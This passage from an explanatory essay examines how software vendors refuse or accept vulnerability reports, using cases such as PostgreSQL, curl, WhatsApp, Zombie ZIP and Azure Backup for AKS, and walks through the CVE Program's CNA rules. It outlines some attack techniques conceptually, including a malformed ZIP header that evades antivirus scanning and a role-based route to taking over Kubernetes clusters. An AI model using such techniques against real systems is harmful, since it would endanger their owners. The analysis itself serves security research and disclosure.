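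SnakeYAML's maintainer made the safe mode the default for everyone who upgraded. Snyk's *SnakeYaml 2.0* (2023) warns that this change is likely to break existing code. Some people never received it, because Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, judged it infeasible to adapt the fix to older copies of the library. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-1471* (2022) shows that its long-term support release 24.04 still had no fix in August 2025. Others had to upgrade for no security benefit. *Upgrade to SnakeYaml 2.2 and use SafeConstructor to mitigate CVE-2022-1471*, from the modelling platform Simantics, notes that the old versions appeared to be safe if a program used the safe mode, but that scanners would flag them anyway.

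Unlike both projects, Google runs the service, so it could change the rules for every customer at once, including those who had never heard of the problem. It did so in stages. On May 7, 2026, Gemini began blocking unrestricted keys that nobody had used for a long time, which presumably broke very little. Later that month, according to Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, Google's AI Studio began issuing a different type of key that by default works only with Gemini. On June 19, Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted key of the old type, as Google told developers.

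Some programs still broke. The new keys start with different characters, and a developer complained in *Request to Restore Standard ‘AIza’ API Key Format for My Account* that many third-party tools rejected them. Another developer wrote in *AQ. prefix API key returns 401* that they could not get a new key to work with Google's own Python software. Google declined to bring back the old format and asked for reports of anything that failed.

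The last stage would be the most disruptive. Google announced that from September 2026 Gemini would reject every key of the old type, including those that customers had restricted in June to keep their programs running. It is unclear whether Google kept to that date. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on November 29, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys.

Anyscale left Ray's new login off by default, so almost nothing has broken and customers can upgrade without changing their code. Clusters that were open to the internet stay open after the upgrade unless somebody sets a token.

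## Refusals that held up

If vendors could never refuse a report, they would have to remove useful features and warn customers about dangers that don't exist. Most sound refusals get little attention, but a few became public because someone else announced a vulnerability the vendor did not accept.

### PostgreSQL

In 2019 the security company Trustwave announced a vulnerability in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. A PostgreSQL superuser, the account with full control of the database, can use the COPY PROGRAM command to run other programs on the server. The finding got a CVE record, CVE-2019-9193, and a lot of press coverage. The PostgreSQL project replied in *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) that the command works as designed. Superusers, and anyone they give a particular role, may act as the operating system account that runs the database, and the project promises no security boundary between a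 superuser and that account. For that reason PostgreSQL will not run under the operating system's administrator account, which would give database superusers control of the whole machine.

The before-and-after test supports the PostgreSQL project, because superusers could already run programs on the server before COPY PROGRAM existed, for example by adding functions written in Python. In *When a vulnerability is not a vulnerability*, the PostgreSQL developer Hagander also corrects Trustwave's claim that people with permission only to read the server's files could run commands too. The developer Tom Lane wrote on the project's mailing list, in reply to Verite's *CVE-2019-9193 about COPY FROM/TO PROGRAM* (2019), that somebody at Trustwave had contacted the project before Trustwave published its post and had agreed that the command didn't violate PostgreSQL's security model.

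PostgreSQL's argument was stronger than its documentation. The manual described the command and who could use it, but Lane could not remember any page that stated the security model as a whole. The project has since written such a page. Under PostgreSQL's *Security Information*, nothing a superuser does counts as a vulnerability, but the project generally accepts reports that an ordinary user can become a superuser.

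A reader of Hagander's post objected that documenting a security hole doesn't excuse it. The reader's example was WMF, a Windows image format with a documented feature that Microsoft removed because attackers could use it. Hagander accepted the principle but denied that COPY PROGRAM was a hole. The WMF feature let a stranger run code by getting somebody to view a picture, whereas COPY PROGRAM is useful only to someone who already controls the database.

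The record is still in the catalogue, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) lists a severity of 7.2 and an EPSS score of 91.7%, which is a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next thirty days. The estimate may well be right, because an attacker who has stolen a superuser's password has an obvious use for the command. Hagander himself wrote that many installations are vulnerable because their owners let applications or remote users log in as superusers. Frequent attacks can therefore show that customers need help without showing that the feature is flawed. PostgreSQL can put more of the responsibility on customers than Cisco could with Smart Install, which accepted commands from anyone who could reach the switch.

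### curl

In August 2023 somebody filed another CVE record for PostgreSQL without telling the project, this time about an attack that again required special privileges. That month somebody also filed one without telling curl, an open-source tool and library for transferring data that is built into many products. The curl record concerned an option that sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. In July 2019 Jason Lee had reported that an enormous number would overflow the space curl had for it, turning a wait of millions of years into a very short one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, told him that this was a bug but not a security problem, and closed the report and fixed the bug two days after Lee reported it.

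Four years later an anonymous person had the bug published as CVE-2020-19909. Stenberg learned of it three days afterwards from a message to a curl mailing list, according to his blog post *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (daniel.haxx.se, 2023). By then the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had scored it 9.8 out of 10, and other sites were copying the score.

Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE refused but marked it as disputed. In its reply, which appears in curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), MITRE argued that the overflow was a real weakness and could cause a denial of service, because curl might retry "much more often than is documented/requested".

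MITRE's argument is weak, because anyone who can choose the delay can set it to one second. The overflow would help an attacker only if some other program let strangers choose the delay and enforced a minimum but no maximum. Even then, curl would only retry a transfer sooner than it should. Some of Stenberg's critics objected that C leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so in theory anything could happen. Stenberg answered that people could easily test the bug on many systems, and that it wasn't a security problem on any of them.

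The NVD was more flexible. Its original score described an attacker who could remotely take over a system without logging in. After reading public discussions of the bug, including some on Reddit, it cut the score to 3.3, for an attacker who already has an account on the machine and can cause a minor disruption. Stenberg's *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (daniel.haxx.se, 2023) reports that the NVD told him the record had contained very little information and that its policy in such cases was to assume the worst. That policy protects customers when a serious report is short on detail, but it also means that a vague report can get a higher score than a careful one, and here the maintainers had to get the score corrected.

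Stenberg responded by making curl a CNA, an organisation that can assign CVE identifiers for its own products. daniel.haxx.se's *curl is a CNA* (2024) explains that nobody can now register a curl vulnerability without involving the project, although people can appeal if the project refuses. More than a year later, curl had not had to reject any requests, according to daniel.haxx.se's *How the CNA thing is working out* (2025). Bogus requests may always have been rare, or people may be less likely to make them when they know the maintainers will read them.

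### A record that CERT/CC withdrew

Others besides vendors also need to be able to reject reports. In January 2026 CERT/CC told 29 antivirus makers and other vendors about a technique, later known as Zombie ZIP, from the researcher Christopher Aziz. A ZIP file's header states how its contents are compressed. Aziz changed the header to claim that compressed contents were uncompressed, so antivirus software scanned what looked like meaningless data and missed the malware inside. In tests about a week after publication, around 60 of 63 antivirus products missed it, according to Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026). Malwarebytes sells a competing product, which it says detected the files.

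Only Cisco gave CERT/CC a statement. On February 24 it confirmed that its ClamAV scanner couldn't scan such files, but called the report "a hardening suggestion" and not a vulnerability. CERT/CC published its notice anyway on March 9, under the identifier CVE-2026-0866. On March 12 Ullrich (2026), who presents a daily podcast for the SANS Internet Storm Center, called the issue "a stupid vulnerability in some sense". Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) shows that CERT/CC rejected the record on March 18.

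The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had believed that the ordinary unzipping tools in Windows and Linux could open the altered files. In that case, an attacker could have emailed someone malware that the scanner would miss and the recipient's computer would unpack. Further tests showed that these tools fail with an error and that the attacker needs a special program to recover the malware. CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) therefore describes the technique as a way to disguise files without crossing a security boundary.

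An attacker whose program is already running on the victim's computer doesn't need a malformed ZIP file, because the program could just as easily decrypt or download the malware. Antivirus software may also catch the malware once the program unpacks it. Cisco was therefore right, though it could still improve its scanner. CERT/CC kept its advice that vendors consider warning customers about malformed headers. It tested the attack thoroughly only after publication, but it admitted and explained the mistake within weeks.

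### WhatsApp

WhatsApp's refusal is harder to defend because an attacker could gain something. On January 13, 2017, the Guardian reported that the messaging app had a "backdoor" that others could use to read encrypted messages. According to The Conversation's *Was The Guardian's WhatsApp reporting irresponsible or fake news?*, the report drew on work from the previous year by Tobias Boelter, a doctoral student at Berkeley.

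WhatsApp encrypts each message with a key belonging to the recipient's phone, so the company's server can pass the message on but can't read it. The EFF, a digital rights group, illustrated the problem with an example. Alice sends Bob a message while he is offline, and Bob drops his phone in a lake. When he installs WhatsApp on a new phone, the app creates a new key, which can't open the waiting message. Signal would not deliver the message, but would tell Alice that Bob's key had changed and let her decide whether to resend it. WhatsApp had Alice's phone automatically encrypt the message again with the new key and resend it. It warned her only afterwards, and only if she had turned warnings on.

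Whoever controlled the server could abuse this by pretending that Bob had a new phone and giving Alice's phone their own key. Her phone would then send them the waiting message in a form they could read. The attack would not work on messages that WhatsApp had already marked as delivered, though the attacker could presumably delay deliveries to collect more.

Signal's founder, whose company had designed the encryption that WhatsApp uses, defended the choice the same day in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (moxie0, 2017), arguing that blocking messages could make some people less safe. Every phone responded to a new key in the same way, so the server couldn't tell who had turned warnings on, and each attack risked exposure. If only the phones with warnings on stopped and waited, the server could identify everyone else and attack them without being noticed.

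If WhatsApp offered blocking as an option, as the EFF suggested, the people who chose it would reveal that others were easier targets. That is a good argument against making blocking optional, but it doesn't apply to blocking for everybody, as Signal does. The case against that is mostly about reliability. WhatsApp had added encryption for more than a billion people, most of whom had never asked for it and would have noticed only that some messages didn't arrive. The EFF thought these people might otherwise use apps that didn't encrypt messages end to end by default.

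The EFF called the behaviour "certainly a vulnerability" but not a backdoor, and thought WhatsApp's default was defensible. That seems right. People reasonably expect that the server can't read an encrypted message, and a warning shown after the message is sent comes too late to protect it. WhatsApp therefore has a stronger case for "won't fix" than for claiming that nothing was wrong. The EFF advised people to consider another app if a single exposed message could endanger them.

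Security researchers objected strongly to the Guardian's story. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci organised an open letter that 72 experts eventually signed. The letter, which appears in GI-Radar's *Dear Guardian Editors*, compared the story to a headline announcing that vaccines kill people. Threatpost's *Coalition of Cryptographers, Researchers Urge Guardian to Retract WhatsApp Story* quotes the letter's description of WhatsApp's behaviour as "a measured tradeoff that poses a remote threat in return for real benefits".

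The Guardian dropped the word "backdoor" within eight hours but left in much of the alarm that depended on it. *Guardian Readers' Editor says mistakes in WhatsApp security article* (Mayhew, 2017) reports that in June the paper's readers' editor, Paul Chadwick, concluded that the article had overstated its case and that the paper had not tested the claim with enough experts. Chadwick confirmed that a Turkish official had used the story to discourage people from using WhatsApp. The story had also confused some activists who were moving to WhatsApp from a less secure service. Chadwick couldn't tell whether such effects were widespread, and he declined to retract the whole story because he thought the public should know about the trade-off.

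### The burden of weak reports

Vendors also need to refuse reports because so many are weak. Most of the reports Google receives are invalid, but it has a large security staff to handle them. Open-source projects often have only a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, who may spend hours disproving a claim that took minutes to write.

Some of the best evidence comes from research on fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs. Academics who invent new fuzzers often count CVE records to show that their tools find real flaws. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, randomly chose 35 papers that claimed such records and traced all 339 of them.

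| What had happened to the record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and the maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged the bug | 145 | 43% |
| Still reserved, with no public details | 88 | 26% |
| The maintainers had ignored the report | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid, including duplicates and formally disputed records | 37 | 11% |

The results don't show that 57% of the claims were false. A reserved record has an identifier but no published description, often because the researchers never asked for its release, so outsiders can't judge it. A maintainer's silence doesn't show that a report was wrong either. In 14 of the ignored cases, the project had been abandoned for years or had hardly any users. Of the 182 records that somebody had accepted or found invalid, about 80% were valid.

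Many of the ignored reports were poor. Maintainers tended to ignore memory leaks in programs such as assemblers, which run briefly on a developer's own computer and aren't exposed to attackers. In one small project, six CVE records referred to the same bug. Eighteen of the papers claimed a total of 67 bugs, all of which maintainers had fixed, while the other seventeen claimed 272, of which fewer than a third were valid. Schloegel and colleagues blame the pressure to show real-world impact, and warn that many unwarranted records make maintainers less willing to accept what fuzzers find.

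Researchers outside universities have similar incentives. In a comment on Stenberg's blog, a developer of the network software HAProxy joked that CVE stands for "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer". He had found that thanking people by name in the project's change log usually satisfied them. Another commenter had worked on a project whose users ran security scanners on it and demanded fixes for whatever the scanners flagged. They opened roughly fifty such issues in about four years, none of them exploitable.

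AI has made it much easier to write a plausible report. In early 2026 curl ended its bug bounty after receiving many poor reports, a lot of them written with AI. When a report takes almost no effort to write, even a small chance of a reward makes it worth submitting, and the maintainers have to spend time checking it. Ending the payments removes that incentive, but it also stops rewarding people who do careful work. Refusing every report that AI helped to write would be a mistake, because AI tools also find real flaws.

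Paying maintainers is another possibility. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) describes huntr, a platform that pays reporters for finding flaws and maintainers for fixing them, but doesn't pay anyone for the time spent rejecting invalid reports. The study also found that when a real flaw gets its CVE record late or never, projects that depend on the affected software may not learn that they need to update, which is a reason not to refuse reports too readily.

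### What the sound refusals have in common

Documented intent is a poor guide to whether a refusal will last. PostgreSQL's refusal held up, and the behavior was documented as intended, but the refusals over curl's overflow and the gap in Cisco's scanner also held up, though nobody intended either flaw. Rails and SnakeYAML eventually changed their defaults even though the disputed features were documented and worked as intended.

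Whether a vendor gave public reasons doesn't separate the refusals that held up from those that were later reversed, either. The Rails and SnakeYAML maintainers and Signal all defended their positions publicly before changing their products. Publishing reasons is useful mainly because other people can find mistakes in them. If Microsoft had published its mistaken reason for refusing the Follina report, a researcher could have corrected it quickly.

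The attacker's gain is a much better guide to whether a refusal holds up. The behavior described in the PostgreSQL, curl and Zombie ZIP reports gave an attacker essentially nothing new. But the problems with Rails, Steam and Google's API keys gave attackers something they were not supposed to have, and the arguments for refusing those reports didn't change that.

The burden a fix would place on users explains most of the remaining differences between these cases. An attacker could gain something from WhatsApp's behaviour, but blocking messages would have inconvenienced a great many people, and making the blocking optional would have exposed some of them. The changes to Signal Desktop and KeePass inconvenienced users much less, so they were worth making even though they stopped only some attackers.

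A refusal can also look sound only because nobody has tested it properly. Microsoft's decision on DogWalk would have seemed to belong with these cases for most of the time it stood, although it was weak from the start. PostgreSQL's refusal holds even if attackers stay interested, because a successful attack gives a superuser only the access a superuser already has.

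## Who can overrule a vendor in the CVE system

When curl became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it gained the right to decide first whether a flaw in curl gets a CVE record. Microsoft has the same right over its own products. In principle, though, a vendor's decision isn't final. Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and a Root can decide that a vulnerability exists after the vendor has denied it.

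A decision to overrule a vendor leads only to a CVE record. Nobody in the CVE system can make a vendor change its product or pay a researcher, but customers who rely on the catalogue are likely to miss a flaw that isn't in it.

The current rules are version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026. Each CNA works within a defined scope, which for a vendor is usually its own products. Top-level Roots rank above Roots, and the CVE Board ranks above both. The Board approves the rules and can revoke a CNA's status. A CNA of last resort assigns identifiers when no ordinary CNA will. MITRE is a top-level Root, a CNA of last resort and the programme's secretariat.

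### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because implicit policies count, a vendor that says its product is "working as designed" can't escape the definition just by never writing a promise down. Signal's support manager said the company had never claimed to protect stored messages, but people who learn that an app encrypts its database will naturally assume their stored messages are protected.

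The definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on what the engineers intended or whether the vendor is willing to fix it. CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, so "won't fix" is no reason to withhold a record. If a vendor decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. No such rule applies when a vendor decides that one doesn't exist, so a Root can make its own judgment.

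The rules use "must" for duties, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Nearly all the guidance on what counts as a vulnerability uses "should" or "may", so a CNA can depart from it without clearly breaking a rule.

Rule 4.1.3, on insecure default settings, is the most relevant to vendors who say that customers must configure a product safely. In the previous version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), the rule was a single sentence stating that CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. Version 4.2.0 keeps that principle and adds criteria for applying it. CNAs should count a default as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly, or if it makes the product behave in a surprising or poorly documented way. They may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently well documented. They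 should not count an authorised user's change to the default as a vulnerability if people commonly understand the change or the vendor has documented it well.

Some of the earlier refusals look weaker under this guidance. Cisco's default for Smart Install allowed a very direct attack, and Google's decision to let old Maps keys access Gemini surprised nearly everyone who had published one. Google's position on Config Connector looks stronger because the broad permissions are not the default. But the exclusion still depends on good documentation, and Varonis had criticised Google's documentation.

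Under rule 4.1.4, CNAs should not treat a physical attack as a vulnerability unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against it. Microsoft's promise about BitLocker would qualify. If a phone erases its data after several wrong passcodes, a way around that limit counts as a vulnerability, but a way to read a device's memory doesn't if the vendor never promised to protect it. An implicit policy doesn't seem to be enough here, so a vendor that promises less about physical attacks can expect fewer CVE records.

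Rule 4.1.13 lets a CNA decide that something has become a vulnerability because expectations have changed, even if nobody has altered the product. The CVE Program's examples are encryption methods that faster computers have made breakable and unencrypted protocols that people once tolerated. Smart Install, with its older threat model, would be a natural candidate. But the rule doesn't require a CNA to make this decision, and the vendor usually decides first.

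Rule 4.4.3 favours the researcher in doubtful cases. A CNA that has made a reasonable effort and still can't reach a clear decision should "err on the side of assignment", so that people have a common name for the problem while they argue about it. The rule doesn't affect a vendor that is sure it is right, as most vendors in these disputes were. It could matter more to a Root that has heard two credible but contradictory accounts.

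### Two routes after a refusal

Anyone who wants an identifier must first ask the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor. The CVE Program calls this the right of first refusal. If the vendor says no, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

If the flaw is public, rule 4.2.1.2 gives the vendor 72 hours to respond. If the vendor declines, doesn't answer, or has already announced that it won't assign identifiers for this sort of flaw, an appropriate Root must decide for itself whether there is a vulnerability. If it decides there is, it must tell another CNA to assign an identifier as quickly as possible, and no later than 72 hours after the Root learned of the refusal. On a literal reading, the whole process could take about six days.

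If the flaw isn't public and the vendor finds no vulnerability, rule 4.2.1.3 requires the person asking for the identifier to start a dispute. Under the rules, CNAs are supposed to try to settle the disagreement with the people involved first, and a separate policy covers the procedure after that. The rules themselves set no deadline for a dispute.

Until August, rule 4.2.1.3 also sent people into a dispute when the vendor agreed that there was a vulnerability but chose not to give it an identifier. In *Separating vulnerability determination from first refusal*, on GitHub, zmanion argued that whether a vulnerability exists should be treated separately from who should assign the identifier. The CVE Program adopted the idea. If the vendor accepts the flaw but won't assign an identifier, a requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope may now assign one without a dispute. It may also ask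 a CNA of last resort, but the wording leaves it unclear whether an independent researcher can ask one too.

The proposal would have required both the vendor and the requester to follow the dispute process when the vendor found no vulnerability. The adopted rule favours vendors by requiring only the requester to do so.

These are the changes in version 4.2.0 that bear most on refusals:

| Subject | Version 4.1.0 (May 2025) | Version 4.2.0 (August 2026) |
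|---|---|---|
| Insecure defaults | One sentence: CNAs should treat them as vulnerabilities | Detailed guidance, with an exception for defaults that are widely known and well documented |
| Ways around detection | Normally not a vulnerability, unless for example the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern | Also covers ways around exploit mitigations; normally not a vulnerability, unless for example the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw |
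| Unpublished flaw that the vendor accepts but won't give an identifier | The requester must start a dispute | A requester that is a CNA with suitable scope may assign one |
| Terms for requesting an identifier | No rule | A CNA must offer a way to ask that doesn't restrict assignment or publication, or it loses its first refusal |
| Ordering a record in urgent cases | Top-level Roots only | Roots as well |

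The second row brings the CVE system closer to Microsoft's view of defence-in-depth features. For instance, address space layout randomisation is an exploit mitigation, so a way around it would not normally get a CVE record.

The rule about terms should help researchers who report through bug bounty platforms. When Kravets reported his first Steam flaw, a HackerOne employee forbade him to publish it. A CNA that accepts requests only under such terms now seems to give up its right to decide first.

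The last change lets an ordinary Root order a record for a public flaw in urgent circumstances. The revision history in version 4.2.0 doesn't list it. It could be one of the more useful changes, because fewer people have to agree before someone overrules a slow vendor.

### When do the 72 hours start?

On January 7, 2026, the CVE Board (2026) discussed a dispute without naming the parties. A researcher had reported a flaw involving open-source software to a vendor that was itself a CNA, and the vendor did not consider it a vulnerability. A second CNA raised the researcher's case with MITRE, which put the two CNAs in touch. The second CNA later published a record, so the vendor's refusal to recognize the flaw did not keep it out of the catalogue. It is unclear from the minutes whether MITRE overruled the vendor or the vendor gave way.

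A participant in the discussion explained that the 72-hour period for assigning an identifier begins only once someone has decided that a vulnerability exists, not when the researcher sends the report. That is sensible for ordinary reports, because an engineer may need weeks to reproduce a complicated flaw. But it fits badly with the rule on public flaws, under which the Root's 72 hours begin when the Root learns of the vendor's refusal, before it has decided anything. If the period begins only after the decision, a Root can take as long as it likes to decide, and the deadline limits little more than the time it then takes to issue the identifier.

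Board members agreed that unclear wording had caused misunderstandings, and assigned the secretariat to draft an explanation of the rules. Version 4.2.0, released seven months later, did not change the text of the rule on public flaws, so a researcher who reads it will probably still expect an answer within days.

### Does this reward publication?

If a vendor refuses to assign a CVE ID, a researcher who publishes the flaw is entitled, at least in theory, to a Root's decision, while one who keeps it private has to start a dispute and argue it. This gives anyone who mainly wants a CVE record a reason to publish, even if users have no patch.

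The difference is reasonable because the catalogue exists to give each public flaw a shared name, and a CNA may not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody expects to disclose. A record would do little for customers before the flaw is published, but they need one quickly afterwards because attackers can read the description too. CERT/CC's advice would also let the researcher publish at that point.

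The rule probably matters most to researchers who are willing to wait. Someone who thinks the vendor has misunderstood the report may prefer a private review by a third party, but in the CVE system that is slower and takes more work than publishing. Board members complained in January that disputes are handled in email threads between several organisations, which delays decisions and makes the history of a case hard to follow. If researchers could expect a prompt private ruling, fewer of them would have a reason to publish first.

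Publishing a vulnerability doesn't guarantee that it will get a CVE record. A Root may agree with the vendor, and it isn't clear what a researcher can do if no Root takes up the case.

### Azure Backup for AKS

O'Leary's dispute with Microsoft shows what can happen when a researcher starts with the private route. It began in March 2026, while version 4.1.0 was in force, and concerned a service that backs up clusters in AKS, Azure's version of Kubernetes. The service needs full administrator rights over a cluster, which it receives through an Azure mechanism called Trusted Access.

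O'Leary (2026) reports in *Microsoft Silently Patched a CVSS 9.9 Privilege Escalation in Azure Backup* that someone with the Backup Contributor role, which includes no Kubernetes permissions, could make Azure grant those rights automatically by turning on backup for a cluster. Through the backup service, that person could read the cluster's secrets or introduce malicious software, and so effectively control it. O'Leary classed this as a confused deputy, the same kind of flaw he reported in Google's Config Connector that month.

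O'Leary reported the finding to Microsoft on March 17. Microsoft rejected the report on April 13, saying that the attacker would already have administrator access to the cluster. O'Leary calls this "factually incorrect" because, in his account, the attack itself provides that access. He took the finding to CERT/CC on April 14. By April 16, CERT/CC had validated it, assigned it the number VU#284781 and scheduled publication for June 1.

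On May 4, Lisa Olson of Microsoft, who also sits on the CVE Board, emailed MITRE to recommend against a CVE record. Nothing in O'Leary's account suggests she was acting for anyone other than Microsoft. He writes that Microsoft repeated its argument about existing access and described his report as AI-generated. Vendors now receive many poor AI-written reports, which may explain some impatience, but whether AI wrote a report has no bearing on whether the attack works. On May 6, CERT/CC closed the case, citing the hierarchy of CNAs, and O'Leary published on May 12.

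In a public statement that Sharma quotes, Microsoft says the behaviour is expected and requires "pre-existing administrative privileges within the customer's environment". This is vaguer than its earlier claim about administrator access to the cluster. Azure's permissions are separate from those inside Kubernetes, so someone can have extensive rights over a cluster as an Azure resource without having any inside it. If turning on backup required extensive Azure rights, Microsoft could be right about the privileges and O'Leary about the missing Kubernetes permissions. But O'Leary maintains that the Backup Contributor role was enough. Someone could have settled the point by trying the attack from an account with only that role.

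CERT/CC's agreement is the best evidence for O'Leary's version, but it is hard to judge how strong that evidence is. CERT/CC closed the case before publishing its planned notice, so its reasoning is known only through O'Leary. It took just two days to agree, and "validated" could mean anything from a full reproduction to a judgement that the report was credible. CERT/CC can also be wrong, as it had been about Zombie ZIP the month before.

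#### The disputed fix

O'Leary also says that Microsoft fixed the flaw without telling anyone. When he tried the attack again in May, it failed with an error message he had not seen in March. Azure had previously set up Trusted Access automatically when someone turned on backup, but now somebody had to set it up by hand first. Azure also checked that the vault and the cluster had certain permissions. In most organisations, these steps would presumably need approval from someone with authority over the cluster. O'Leary's main complaint was that no such approval had been required.

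Microsoft told Sharma that "no product changes were made to address this report". That statement would still be true if Microsoft had changed the product for another reason, such as a redesign already under way, and the change happened to block the attack. O'Leary compared two of his own tests about two months apart, and a difference between the test setups could produce an error about a missing permission. But he describes several new requirements that are consistent with one another, so a real change seems more likely than a mistake in testing. Microsoft could clear this up by saying when and why it introduced the requirements.

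Under the new rules, if a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that the vulnerability existed. A vendor can avoid this by giving a different reason for the change, or none, so the rule may give vendors another motive to fix vulnerabilities silently.

The dates matter more to customers than the reason. If O'Leary is right, anyone who had the Backup Contributor role before May could have taken over a cluster, and a later fix wouldn't undo a takeover. Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* suggests that companies review who held the role and check their backup activity. Without a CVE record or an advisory, most companies would have no reason to.

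#### Why nobody overruled Microsoft

Sharma concludes that CERT/CC's closure effectively left Microsoft with final authority over CVE records for its own products. This fairly describes what happened, but the rules did not require it. Microsoft had a right to decide first, but while the flaw was private, CERT/CC or O'Leary could have disputed its decision, as the second CNA did in the case the Board discussed in January. O'Leary's timeline doesn't mention a formal dispute.

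The CNA hierarchy is also a strange reason to close the whole case, because it governs who may assign CVE identifiers, and the CVE Program expressly leaves disclosure policy to others. CERT/CC could have published its notice under its own number, without a CVE record, and included Microsoft's objection. It may have had other reasons for closing the case, such as doubts about the finding after hearing Microsoft's side.

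The other route should have become available once O'Leary published. Microsoft had already said it would not assign an identifier, so a Root had to decide whether there was a vulnerability. MITRE, a top-level Root, had known about the disagreement since at least May 4, but O'Leary reports no ruling. A Root may have considered the case and agreed with Microsoft. If so, customers and researchers would benefit from seeing its reasons.

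O'Leary turned to VulDB, a vulnerability database outside the CVE system. Writing as olearysec (2026), he submitted the flaw in *Azure 2026-03-17 Incorrect Privilege Assignment* on May 13, and VulDB accepted it on June 1. VulDB's *Microsoft Azure Backup for AKS 2026-03-17 权限提升* (2026) labels the flaw "disputed" and gives it a number from GCVE, an alternative to the CVE catalogue. VulDB rated the flaw's severity at 7.2, compared with O'Leary's 9.9. The entry's CVE identifier field reads "Not possible due to CNA Operational Rules", which overstates the obstacle, since those rules assign the decision to a Root.

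O'Leary objected to the "disputed" label in a comment, arguing that it reflected Microsoft's first response and not the later change to the product. But Microsoft still denied in May that there was a vulnerability, so the label seems accurate. Codekeeper's *'Confused Deputy' Vulnerabilities Found in Azure and Google Cloud*, written after O'Leary disclosed ConfigConfusion on June 18, still describes the Azure flaw as having no CVE record. It adds that he was presenting both cases at Black Hat USA 2026, a large security conference.

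### How often people dispute records

Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to run a vulnerability response team at CISA, used a script that searches the catalogue's history to count disputed records on the day of the January meeting. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) gives his results.

| Year in the identifier | Records | Tagged "disputed" when counted | Rejected after a dispute |
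|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

About one record in 300 for 2025 had ever carried the disputed tag, and most of those records were not rejected. The tag mainly shows that people disagree, as with KeePass's triggers and Ray's missing login. The rejection rate was unusually high for 2024, at 44% of disputed records, compared with about 13% for 2025. Beardsley noticed the difference but didn't explain it. Some of the 2025 disputes were probably still open in January, so that year's rate may rise, but that can't explain the low rate for 2023.

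Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because the process is so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it, or because most records are basically sound. His counts can't show which explanation is right, since they include only disputes over existing records. A dispute tag can show that a vendor objects to a record somebody else created, as curl did, but not that a researcher objects to a vendor's refusal to create one.

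Azure Backup for AKS is therefore not counted in the 2026 total, although the researcher, the vendor and a national coordinator all took positions on it. ConfigConfusion is also left out as long as it has no record, as is the Windows search flaw that Microsoft rated Moderate. Even a successful appeal can go unnoticed, because the record that the second CNA published in the Board's case could have looked like any other.

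A few refusals may be among the 1,545 identifiers from 2025 that CNAs reserved and then rejected without publishing. Beardsley attributes these rejections mostly to housekeeping, for example when a CNA finds a duplicate or decides that there was no bug. Some researchers might have disagreed that there was no bug, but the catalogue doesn't record whether any did.

To find out how often vendors wrongly refuse records, somebody would need to know how many requests each CNA turned down, how many of the rejected requesters appealed, and how the Roots ruled. Roots could publish these numbers without describing any unpatched flaw, but they might struggle to compile them now. In January, Board members discussed building a shared system to track disputes and the history of assignments, and suggested a working group to decide what the system should do.

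## What moves a vendor from outside

A CVE record doesn't oblige a vendor to change its product, so anyone who wants a change needs another way to press for it. Attackers sometimes create that pressure by exploiting the flaw, as they did with Follina and DogWalk, but by then somebody has been hurt. Otherwise, researchers can publish their findings, regulators or legislators can intervene, and customers can sue. Since September 2026, a European law has also required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

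### A conference talk about Google sign-in

Publishing cannot force a vendor to act, but it makes a bad refusal embarrassing and lets other people check the vendor's reasoning. Sometimes the prospect of publication is enough to persuade the vendor to act.

In September 2024 Dylan Ayrey, the chief executive of Truffle Security, told Google about a weakness in "Sign in with Google", the button that lets people use a Google account to log in to other companies' services. Ayrey explains in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw* that Google sends the service a few facts about the user, including an email address and the employer's domain. Many services rely on those two facts alone to identify the user. When a startup fails and gives up its domain, a stranger can buy the domain and re-create the former employees' addresses. This doesn't give the stranger access to their old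 emails, but it does allow the stranger to log in to those services as them. Ayrey bought one such domain and got into old accounts on Slack, Zoom, ChatGPT and HR systems, some of which held social security numbers.

Google closed the report after two days as "Won't fix" and classed it as a fraud and abuse issue. On December 9 the hacker conference ShmooCon accepted Ayrey's talk on the subject. Ten days later Google reopened the report. It then paid him $1,337 and told him it was working on a fix. Google didn't explain the change, but the talk is the most likely reason, because Ayrey's timeline shows no new evidence between October and December.

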